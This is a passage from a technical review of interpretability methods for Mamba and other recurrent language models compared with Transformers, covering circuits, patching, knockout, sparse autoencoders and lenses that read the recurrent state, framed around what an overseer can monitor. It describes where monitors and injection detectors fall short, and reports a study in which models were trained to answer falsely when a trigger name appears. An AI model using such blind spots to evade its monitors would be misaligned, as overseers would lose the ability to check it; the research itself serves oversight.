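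A detector like Attention Tracker could in principle use the same row, but none of these papers tried this on injected instructions. The focus score would need changes first, because it is designed for positive weights. In a recurrent layer, the weight on the user's instruction also tends to shrink as more text follows it, so a long harmless document could look like an attack.

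## Finding the circuit behind an answer in Mamba

Attribution scores show which words an answer depended on, but not what the model did with them. To learn that, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. Knowing the circuit behind a behaviour could help an overseer predict how the model would handle untested inputs.

In Transformers, the search for a circuit usually starts from attention heads. Researchers use a head's attention pattern to guess what the head does, then test the guess by patching. In Mamba, they have to start without attention patterns.

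### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a Transformer with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence that first mentions a trip to the store by Mary and John, then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". The model has to pick the name that occurs only once, a task called *indirect object identification*.

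The team traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. *S-Inhibition heads* bring this information to the last token, where it makes the *Name Mover heads* attend less to "John". The Name Movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Part of this is visible in the attention patterns, because a Name Mover puts a large weight on "Mary" at the last token. The team still needed patching to show that the weight affected the answer.

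### The same task in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the corresponding circuit in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. They chose the smallest Mamba model that does the task well, with an accuracy of about 96%. They used prompts with three names because prompts with two turned out to be so easy that the results were misleading. In one prompt, three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the model has to complete "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to" with "Lucas".

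They used three methods to find the layers that matter:

- *Patching.* They changed one name so that the correct answer changed too, and copied a layer's input at one token from the changed run into the original run. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.
- *Ablation.* They set each layer's output to zero. The model again could not do without layers 0 and 39, although they could remove about half of all layers together with little loss of accuracy.
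- *Blocking the exchange between tokens.* They fed every layer's convolution, and through it the state update, with values from the changed prompt. They then restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every set of restored layers, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them.

Layer 0 seems to work mainly on each token separately, while layer 39 moves names between tokens. Within layer 39, the convolution first shifts each name one token later, and the state update then carries it to the last token. When the researchers cut the layer's outgoing connections at every token except the last, the accuracy of a pared-down circuit fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

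The researchers could also control the answer by editing the values entering layer 39's state update. They averaged these values for each name and position. Subtracting the average for one name and adding the average for another made the model rank the new name above the old one more than 95% of the time.

The averages for the first three name positions were interchangeable, but the averages for the fourth and fifth, where names appear a second time, were much less compatible with them. The convolution cannot produce this difference, because in this model it reaches back only two tokens and covers much the same context at the third and fifth names. Some earlier layer must therefore have marked the repeated names, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not find out how.

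| Step | GPT-2 small | Mamba, 370 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated names | Several kinds of heads | Somewhere before layer 39 |
| Exclude them | S-Inhibition heads | Unknown |
| Bring the remaining name to the last token | Name Mover heads | Layer 39 |
| Turn it into the output | Mostly the Name Movers themselves | Later layers, in an unknown way |

The Mamba account is also coarser. It names whole layers, and layer 39 has 2,048 channels, each with its own state.

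The researchers tried to automate the search. *Edge attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and the software keeps the smallest set of connections that preserves a chosen accuracy. A second tool, ACDC, removed further connections within the layers. The resulting circuit was right on 88% of new prompts. These tools work without attention patterns, but they produce only a list of connections, and people still have to work out what each one does.

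### Following a recalled fact

A model can solve the indirect-object task using only names in the prompt, but to complete "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", it has to recall a fact from training. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced such facts through a Mamba model and Pythia, a Transformer, both with 2.8 billion parameters.

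They ran the model on a second prompt with another subject, such as Pelé, and copied in single values from the Jordan run. They measured each value's *indirect effect*:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

Each p is the probability of "basketball". If p is 0.80 in the Jordan run, 0.05 in the Pelé run and 0.50 after patching, the indirect effect is (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.6, so the copied value restored 60% of the difference.

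Across 400 facts, two places in Mamba's residual stream had large effects. One was the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers. The other was the last token of the prompt after about layer 46 of 64. Earlier researchers had found the same two places in Transformers, where MLPs at the subject look up facts about it and attention heads later fetch the relevant one.

Mamba has no MLPs, and its components' roles were less clearly divided than those in Pythia. The output of the state update mattered mainly at the end of the prompt, much as attention does. But no component of Mamba matched Pythia's MLPs, which have a strong effect only at the subject.

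Sharma and colleagues also changed facts that Mamba recalls by editing a single weight matrix, for example so that the model would name England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. The edits worked in many early and middle layers, most reliably in the matrix that writes the layer's result into the residual stream. Their success is weak evidence of where Mamba stores the fact, since earlier work on Transformers found that the best place to edit a fact is often not the place patching identifies.

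### Cutting a connection that has no entry

Patching shows where information is, but not which token it came from. Researchers trace the source with *attention knockout*, blocking the flow of information from one token to another and measuring how much less likely the answer becomes.

In a Transformer, the software blocks attention to a word by setting its comparison score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. In the first example of an attention pattern, "she" had weights of 0.67 for "Anna", 0.09 for "slept" and 0.24 for itself. Blocking "Anna" raises the weight for "slept" to 0.27 and for "she" to 0.73, because the softmax redistributes the 0.67 between them.

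Mamba has no attention scores, but its implicit attention matrix gives how much of an earlier token's input reaches a later output, and researchers can subtract that amount. Sharma and colleagues tried this and found that the model could often still use information from the blocked token. The convolution had already copied some of that information into the next three positions, which passed it on. The nonlinear function after the convolution prevented them from subtracting these copies exactly.

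They therefore used a coarser intervention, replacing the blocked token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 other tokens, across ten neighbouring layers. This stops the token from sending information to any later token through those layers, so the intervention can't isolate the link to the last token.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to cutting a single link by setting its entry in the implicit attention matrix to zero in nine neighbouring layers. They accepted that information could still leak through the convolution. A drop in the answer's probability still shows that the link carried useful information, but the link may have carried some even if the probability doesn't drop.

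Zeroing an entry in Mamba also differs from zeroing one in a Transformer because the other weights stay the same, so nothing replaces the lost input. The blocked token's decay still acts on everything before it, so this kind of knockout doesn't detect a token whose main effect was to erase earlier content.

Endy and colleagues used 672 facts that all the models they compared could complete, such as who owns Beats Music. The table shows what happened when they blocked information from different parts of the prompt from reaching the last token.

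| Tokens cut off from the last token | GPT-2 | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("Beats Music") | Large drop in the later middle layers | Same | Same |
| Relation ("is owned by") | Large drop in early layers | Drop, then a sharp rise, in late layers | Drop, then a sharp rise, in late layers |
| First token | Large drop | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Drop, then a sharp rise, in late layers | Little effect |

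The match on the subject held for models of several sizes and also appeared in Llama 3 and Mistral. The first-token difference likely arises because attention weights must sum to one, while Mamba's weights have no such constraint. When no token has useful information for an attention head, the head often puts its weight on the first token.

When the researchers cut the last token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They don't explain why. The intervention may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case the drops in probability from similar interventions are somewhat suspect too.

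The two studies differ on which layers matter for the relation, but both can be right. Sharma and colleagues found that blocking the words outside the subject did the most damage in the early middle layers, where it cut the answer's probability by up to half. Endy and colleagues found that relation words mattered in late layers. Sharma and colleagues blocked these words from all later tokens, while Endy and colleagues blocked them only from the last one. The relation may therefore first pass to neighbouring tokens and reach the end of the prompt through them.

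Mamba offers one shortcut that attention lacks. Part of each channel's decay is a fixed weight, so researchers can identify the channels that decay slowly without running the model. Endy and colleagues found that cutting the link from the subject in only the slowest third of the channels had nearly the same effect as cutting it in all of them, while cutting it in the fastest third had almost no effect. A search for facts carried over a distance can therefore start with the slow channels.

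### How different models look up a stored pair

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compares the circuits of several architectures on one simple task, *associative recall*. A model reads pairs of letters (keys) and numbers (values), such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then reads "C" and has to answer "3". The researchers trained small models from scratch on lists of 32 pairs.

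They then changed the relevant key, which ruined the answer, and restored the second layer's original input at a single token each time. If restoring it at the value brings the answer back, the first layer must have stored the key there for the second layer to find, which is the two-step method of an induction head. If restoring it at the final query brings the answer back, the first layer had already retrieved the answer. The figures are the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for the widest models.

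| Model | Unchanged | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention. DeltaNet is the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet. Mamba and DeltaNet do in one layer what attention does in two.

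Arora and colleagues found that Mamba also works in two steps within that layer, but with different parts. The convolution combines the key with its value, and the state update retrieves the pair later. In nine of the ten trained Mamba models that learned the task, the key's information ended up at the token after the value, which is the next key in the list. Without a convolution, Mamba failed the task completely.

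The same delay appears in models trained on ordinary text. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied how a Mamba model with 130 million parameters continues a repeated phrase. If B followed A earlier and A comes up again, the model predicts B. The state of layer 17 mattered most, and the information about A and B entered it one token after B. In the indirect-object task, layer 39 also shifts names one token later. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso know why Mamba does this.

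An overseer who looks for a fact at the token that expresses it may therefore look one position too early. But recurrent layers don't always produce this offset. Arora and colleagues also designed a harder task, in which keys and values could be several tokens apart. Mamba could learn this task without a convolution, and when it did, it used the attention-like method, storing the key at the value's position in one layer and retrieving it in another. Since Mamba-3 can work without the convolution, circuits found in the original Mamba may not carry over to it.

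### When several sets of heads qualify

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, June 2026) reports a case in Mamba-2 where a circuit has no definite location, contrary to an assumption behind all these studies.

They studied the *state sink*, Mamba's counterpart to the heavy attention that Transformers give to the first token. At boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that opens a text, some heads use an unusually large step size, so they overwrite much of their state. To locate the effect, they selected the heads whose step size rose most selectively at the opening marker. These made up about 5% of all heads in a model with 2.7 billion parameters.

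Switching off these heads did far more damage than switching off random heads, which would normally count as finding the circuit. But switching off a second set, chosen only for the strongest activation at the marker, did at least as much damage, although it shared only 13 of its 254 heads with the first. The table gives the extra loss compared with random heads, in nats. One nat of extra loss means the probability of the correct token falls to about 37% of what it was, on average.

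| Model and tokens predicted | First set | Second set | First set without shared heads | Second set without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

At least one of the last two columns is clearly positive in every row, whereas both would be close to zero if the shared heads accounted for the whole effect. Which one is positive depends on the model and the tokens. A monitor that tracked only one of these sets of heads would miss others that matter just as much.

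The signal used to find the heads was also a poor guide to what they do. Changing the step size in the first set of heads raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while removing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The step-size change was fairly mild because it left a learned constant in place. The heads are clearly important, since removing them took the model from passing all 30 trials of finding a fact in a text of about 1,000 tokens to failing all 30.

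Jiang and Zhang did not see the mismatch between signal and effect in the original Mamba, and four Pythia Transformers had no comparable second group of heads. They suspect the mismatch arises in Mamba-2 because all channels in a head share one step size, so each head has to serve several purposes. The models also differ in other ways, so this explanation is unproven. As a remedy that takes little work, they suggest locating the circuit again with a second method, then switching off the heads on which the two methods differ.

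### What patching one component at a time can miss

Patching also has a blind spot, which affects every architecture. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, November 2026) shows how it arises when one component feeds another.

Suppose component A normally has the value 1, and B is always computed as twice A, so it is 2. Here are two theories of the output:

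$$Y_1 = A + B, \qquad Y_2 = A + B + (A-1)(B-2A)$$

If a researcher patches A, the model recomputes B as 2A, so the last bracket is zero. If the researcher patches B, A is still 1, so the other bracket is zero. The two theories therefore agree on every experiment that patches only A or only B. But if the researcher sets A to 3 and holds B at 2, the first theory predicts 5 and the second predicts −3.

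The paper also calculates how much can go undetected in this way. A cubic formula in two variables has ten coefficients, and patching A and B separately can determine only seven independent combinations of them, leaving three of the ten degrees of freedom (30.0%) undetermined. With five components, 40 of 56 (71.4%) are undetermined.

These percentages hold only for idealised connections, in which one component is a linear function of the other plus a constant. Under the same idealisation, no such formula is completely hidden if the connection passes through a softmax or a gated form of linear attention. In 185 runs on GPT-2 and two Qwen models, one of them the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, separate patching never missed the interaction completely, but it was much less sensitive than patching both components together. In 171 of the runs, the kind of interaction in the example was more than ten times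 as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both together.

Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test that needs four measurements:

$$T = Y(\text{both changed}) - Y(\text{only } A) - Y(\text{only } B) + Y(\text{neither})$$

"Only A" means that the researcher holds B at its original value. If the effects add up, T is zero. When A changes from 1 to 3 and B from 2 to 4, T is 7 − 5 − 5 + 3 = 0 under the first theory and 3 − (−3) − 5 + 3 = 4 under the second.

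They ran this test on GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. In the median run, T was 2.6% of the Name Mover's typical effect, though individual measurements were often several times larger. A replication on 24 new prompts also gave small values, but the comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. The test doesn't measure how S-Inhibition heads change what the Name Mover attends to, because the researchers set the Name Mover's output themselves.

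The best-known Transformer circuit has passed at least one test of whether its parts combine as described. Nobody seems to have run the test on a Mamba circuit. The test needs no attention patterns, so it could be run on Mamba, and layers 15 and 39 in the indirect-object task would be an obvious place to try it.

### Do both architectures learn the same features?

If Mamba and Transformers represent text in much the same way, researchers could at least use what they know about one to study the other. To test this, Wang and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few *features* from a large set. A feature often responds to something recognisable, such as a digit or a topic.

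The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of Pythia-160M and of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Both models had been trained on the same text. They then ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

| Compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
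|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, autoencoders trained again | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model with a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduced the similarity between features little more than changing the random initialization did. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba above 0.95. Matching features were also at similar relative depths, so a feature from layer 5 of Pythia's 12 tended to appear around layer 10 of Mamba's 24.

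The result depends heavily on comparing features, because Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity when they matched individual neurons instead. Most of the best-matched features were simple ones that respond to a single token, which any language model would need. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. A high correlation means that two features respond to the same text, but the models may use them differently.

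The results of damaging a model are less reassuring. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) disabled the parts of a small Mamba model's activity that vary most with the step size, and made a similar intervention in GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the right answer a lower probability. On questions about capital cities, it rose from 40 to 231 in Mamba but fell from 121 to 79 in GPT-2.

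Mohan and colleagues conclude that Mamba stores facts in relatively few overlapping places. But their selection rule picked 668 of 768 candidates, so the damage may simply have been much more widespread in Mamba. Even so, two models can respond to the same things in a text and still react very differently when someone changes their internal values. A feature's label may transfer between architectures, but researchers have to test the feature's effects again in the new one.

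### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines features and circuits in *attribution graphs*. Each graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. To build one, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with *transcoders*, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run.

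This is because fixed patterns make the contributions add up. In the earlier example, "Anna" had a value of 10 and a weight of 0.67, so it contributed 6.7. With the weight fixed, doubling the value doubles the contribution to 13.4. But the key comes from the same residual stream as the value, and if the key doubles too, the weight rises to 0.94 and the contribution to 18.7. No single number for the connection would then be right for both large and small changes.

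The graph shows what a head moved from a position but not why it attended to that position. For a Name Mover, it would show "Mary" reaching the output but omit the S-Inhibition heads' influence on where the Name Mover attended, and that influence is the core of the circuit.

Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The score that a head computes before the softmax is the dot product of a query and a key, and each is a sum over features. The score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one from the query token and one from the key token. The largest terms show which pairs led the head to attend to that key token. This explains the scores, but the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores too.

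In Mamba, a researcher would have to hold more quantities fixed: the decay A, the write and read vectors B and C, the gate, the scaling factor in SiLU and any normalisation. This makes the layer linear, and the implicit attention matrix can then supply the connections between features. *MambaLRP* already treats most of these quantities as constants. But fixing them would hide what a token erased, as it does in the matrix itself, and why the layer selected that token.

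Something like Anthropic's later method seems possible for Mamba-2, whose implicit attention weight splits into parts:

$$M_{tj} = \Delta_j\,(C_t \cdot B_j)\; e^{A(\Delta_{j+1} + \dots + \Delta_t)}$$

Here Δ is the step size and A is the head's fixed negative number. The product of C and B resembles a query multiplied by a key, so a researcher could also split it into pairs of features. The exponent is a sum over the tokens in between, so it shows which of them erased the content. With A at −1 and step sizes of 0.1, 2 and 0.1, 11% of the content survives, and the middle token contributes 2.0 of the 2.2 in the exponent. A researcher could look for the features that made the middle token's step size so large. The convolution and SiLU would complicate this, because they act before the layer computes B, C and the step size.

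Transcoders stand in for MLPs, which pure Mamba models do not have, so researchers would also need to find features elsewhere, for example with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Hybrid models usually do have MLPs or MoE layers.

Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph of a recurrent or hybrid language model. The closest equivalent is the graph that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso made with edge attribution patching. Its nodes are whole layers at particular tokens. They list a version that uses features as future work.

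## Reading what the recurrent state holds and what it has lost

Sometimes an overseer only needs to know what a model still has in memory, not the circuit behind its answer. For example, the overseer may need to know whether an agent about to make a payment still has the user's spending limit in memory. A Transformer's KV cache at least gives the overseer a definite place to look for the limit. Mamba has only its recurrent state, and researchers have only recently begun to translate its contents into words.

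### Older tools that carry over

Several tools for reading and changing a model's internal values never depended on attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV:

- *Steering* adds a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. The vector is the average difference between the model's internal values on examples with the behaviour and on examples without it.
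- The *tuned lens* turns the residual stream at each layer into a prediction of the next token, using a small transformation that researchers train for that layer.
- Probes look for the true answer to a question inside a model that gives a false one.

All three methods mostly worked. The tuned lens's predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in Transformers. Steering had slightly smaller effects, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 0.2 in BTLM, a Transformer of similar size.

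For the probe test, the researchers trained both models to answer wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and applied them to hard questions with "Bob". The best kind of probe reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, so it could often find the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one. Its scores varied widely by subject. On Mamba, it scored 0.91 on science questions but 0.49, no better than guessing, on one arithmetic task.

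Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state. They subtracted RWKV's state after an instruction to use English from its state after an instruction to use French, and added half the difference to the state once, just before the response. RWKV then wrote its story about dogs in French. Steering through the residual stream usually means adding the vector at every token. Steering both the state and the residual stream had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream also changes the state.

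These experiments show that the state influences what a model writes later. They don't tell an overseer what is in it.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, one of the five methods in Gupta and Tembey's comparison of injection detectors. It translates the residual stream at any layer into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, either immediately or later in the text. Building and using it takes four steps:

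1. Pick a layer and a token in some text. Calculate how a tiny change to each entry of the residual stream there would change each entry of the final layer's residual stream, at that token and at all later ones. The table of these effects is a *Jacobian*.
2. Average the Jacobians over many tokens and 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix J for each layer.
3. To read a new text, multiply its residual stream at that layer by J.
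4. Apply the model's own last step, which turns a final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and sort the scores.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J h)\bigr)$$

where h is the residual stream and W_U is the matrix that produces the scores.

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and in the final layer the first stands for "Seattle" and the second for "coffee". At a middle layer the entries are 1 and 2. The older *logit lens* skips J and applies the last step directly, so it would rank "coffee" first. But suppose the later layers, on average, move the second entry into the first place and half of the first entry into the second. Multiplying by J then gives 2 and 0.5, and "Seattle" comes first. (This leaves out the normalisation.)

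The averaging is meant to separate what a model is generally disposed to say from how it uses a concept in one text. It also determines what the lens can miss. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens weights each direction in the residual stream by the product of three numbers: the average size of its effect, how steady the effect is from one later token to the next, and how similar it is across texts. The last two lie between 0 and 1. A direction with an average effect of 2 and scores of 0.5 on both gets a weight of 0.5, while a direction with an average effect of 1 and scores of 0.9 on both gets 0.81.

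The lens therefore favours things like a document's topic over those that change from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction it selects can account for almost none of the variation in the residual stream. A concept can be missing from the list and still matter to the answer, especially if the model uses it differently in different texts. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

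### A lens for the recurrent state

In September 2026, Wang and Reid extended the method to Mamba in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. They calculated how a small change to each number in a layer's recurrent state would affect the final residual stream. Such a change can act through the layer's current output or its later states, and their main version of the lens includes both routes. The result has the same form as the ordinary lens's result, so they could also scale the two results to the same length and add them.

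They tested the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that the model should need to reach its answer. The score depends on how high the concept ranks in the lens's word list at the best layer. First place scores 1, tenth place scores about 0.5, and anything outside the top 100 scores 0. The table shows average scores for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. The third column shows the better of the logit lens and the tuned lens.

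| Task | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, older lenses | State | Both combined | State, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in several steps | 0.475 | 0.441 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
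| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The recurrent state did better than the residual stream on every task. The gap on order of operations, 0.795 against 0.460, is inflated because the Jacobian lens did unusually badly on the residual stream there. The state's lead is only 0.13 when the tuned lens is used on the residual stream instead. On typo correction, using the older lenses doesn't reduce the state's lead at all.

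A recurrent state has far more numbers than the residual stream, so its lens might have had more chances to hit the right word by luck. To check this, Wang and Reid shuffled the state's numbers before applying the lens (last column). The scores fell sharply, except on poetry, where the unshuffled state's score was already low.

The other Mamba models gave similar results. The better of two state lenses beat the residual stream on five of six tasks for the original Mamba, on five for one version of Mamba-3, and on four for another. The plain sum of both readings beat the residual stream on at least five tasks for every model. An overseer who reads only a Mamba model's residual stream therefore misses part of what the model has computed.

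The scores still overstate how well this would work in practice, because Wang and Reid knew which concept to look for and took its best rank across 63 layers. An overseer who doesn't know the concept gets 63 lists of words for every token, and most of those words may be irrelevant.

### What stays readable as the text continues

On one prompt, Mamba-2 had to name the northern neighbour of the US state that is home to the Space Needle, and it correctly answered Canada. Wang and Reid tracked the rank of the word "Seattle", which never appears in the prompt. In the state of layer 28, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, it also appeared at "Needle", but it was outside the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token.

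An overseer who checked only the residual stream during those words would have concluded that the model had dropped Seattle. But when another prompt asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end and never reached the top 100 in the state, and Mamba-2 still correctly answered 5. Wang and Reid picked both examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common either pattern is.

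In a broader test, the model read lists of 80 words. As it read each list, the researchers counted how many of the words so far were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. They averaged this count over the last 20 words.

| Model | What the lens read | Earlier words found |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | State | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | State | 6.7 |
| Mamba-3, 1.5 billion | State | 5.9 |
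| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion | State of its Mamba-2 layers | 3.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Residual stream | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Residual stream | 0.7 |

Pythia stores earlier words in its KV cache, which this test did not read. The test compared Mamba's memory with the part of Pythia that isn't its memory, so the result does not mean that Mamba remembers more than a Transformer. Wang and Reid list Qwen3.6-27B as a Transformer, with a figure from their earlier study, but Liu and colleagues note that it is a hybrid. The figure for Qwen therefore leaves out both its KV cache and its recurrent state.

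The count also depends on how many layers are read, since each one adds five more places for a word to appear. When Wang and Reid read 23 layers of Mamba-2 instead of 63, they found 3.1 words. A different counting method gave 18.6 words for the same model. None of these figures measures how many words the model could repeat if asked.

### Whether the model uses what the lens finds

Finding a concept with the lens, as with a probe, doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Wang and Reid edited the internal values along the lens's directions for two concepts, an old one (a) and a new one (b). They used two different edits. *Coordinate exchange* swaps the amounts of the two concepts. *Sign-guarded steering* changes the values x to

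$$x + |x\cdot a|\,(b-a)$$

so that it always pushes away from the old concept and toward the new one.

The two edits can have opposite effects. Suppose the values contain 3 of "Canada" and 1 of "Brazil", and the two directions are at right angles. Exchange gives 1 and 3, and steering gives 0 and 4, so both favour "Brazil". But internal values can be negative. If the values contain −3 of "Canada" and 1 of "Brazil", exchange gives 1 and −3, which favours "Canada", while steering gives −6 and 4, which still favours "Brazil".

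They also set two tasks. In the naming task, the prompt asks for any member of a category, such as a country, and the edit succeeds if the new concept enters the model's top five predictions. In the two-hop task, the model has to use the new concept to answer a question. If the question asks for a first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer is "Isaac". For the recurrent models and the hybrid, the researchers edited the residual stream and the state together.

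| Model | Naming, steering | Naming, exchange | Two-hop, steering | Two-hop, exchange | Two-hop, correct before any edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 426 of 446 | 85 of 446 | 4 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 20 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 333 of 335 | 114 of 335 | 6 of 90 | 7 of 90 | 25 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 677 of 728 | 207 of 728 | 0 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 621 of 621 | 130 of 621 | 1 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 49 of 90 |
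| Pythia (no state) | 298 of 399 | 242 of 399 | 2 of 90 | 5 of 90 | 19 of 90 |

Steering put the new concept into Mamba-2's top five in 333 of 335 trials, while exchange produced the requested two-hop answer in only 5 to 15 of 90 trials across the models. These figures aren't directly comparable because both the edits and the tasks differ. But steering also did poorly on the two-hop task, producing the requested answer in only 6 of 90 trials on Mamba-2. The models usually failed by naming the new concept instead of using it, answering "Newton" where they should have said "Isaac". This happened in 37 of the 90 trials on Mamba-2 and 74 on Mamba-3.

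These models are weak at two-hop questions, which is part of the problem. Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 correctly before any edit. On those 25, exchange gave the requested answer five times and steering four times, which is better but still low.

The state affects the answer in some cases. When the researchers steered only the state of Mamba-2, the new concept entered the top five in 258 of 335 trials, and random edits of the same size never did this. Steering only the state of Mamba-3 gave the requested two-hop answer in 16 of 90 trials, although steering the state and the residual stream together gave none. But in another test, all 37 answers stayed correct after the researchers removed ten lens directions from the state in each of Mamba-2's middle layers. Ten directions are a small part of such a large state, and the residual stream may have made up for the loss.

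If "Seattle" appears in the state, an overseer can treat it as a lead, but still has to change something and run the model again to find out whether the answer depends on it.

### Why a fixed-size state has to lose text

A lens can find only what the state still contains. The state also doesn't store each document as a separate entry that an auditor could look up or delete, so the reliable way to find out what one document contributed is to run the text again without it.

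Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on how much a model with a fixed-size state can repeat. Suppose the model reads L random tokens from an alphabet of D and then has to copy them. If its state can take |S| different values, then

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{|S|}{D^{L}}$$

Once the model has read the text, everything it writes depends only on the state. If the state has |S| possible values, the model can produce at most |S| different copies, so it can correctly copy at most |S| of the D^L possible texts of length L over an alphabet of D symbols. For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, and there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so the model can copy at most about 5.8% of them correctly.

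A Transformer avoids this limit because its KV cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer Transformer that can copy very long strings by matching the last few tokens it wrote, much as an induction head would.

The states of real models are too large for the theorem to explain most failures. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, the state of one Mamba-2 layer in Nemotron 3 Super, which has about a million numbers, could hold about a million tokens even at 16 bits per number. But a model with room for a text may not have learned to store it in a form it can read back.

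Experiments suggest that recurrent models often have not retained all of their input. Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of random letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the Transformers to learn the task. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while the Transformers' accuracy fell gradually.

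They then compared existing Mamba and Pythia models on ordinary text. The smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, copied passages far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, and was also better at finding a number in a phone book with 70 or more entries. The largest models of each kind were similar at answering questions about short paragraphs, but Mamba declined faster as the paragraphs got longer.

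### Interference, and knowing the question in advance

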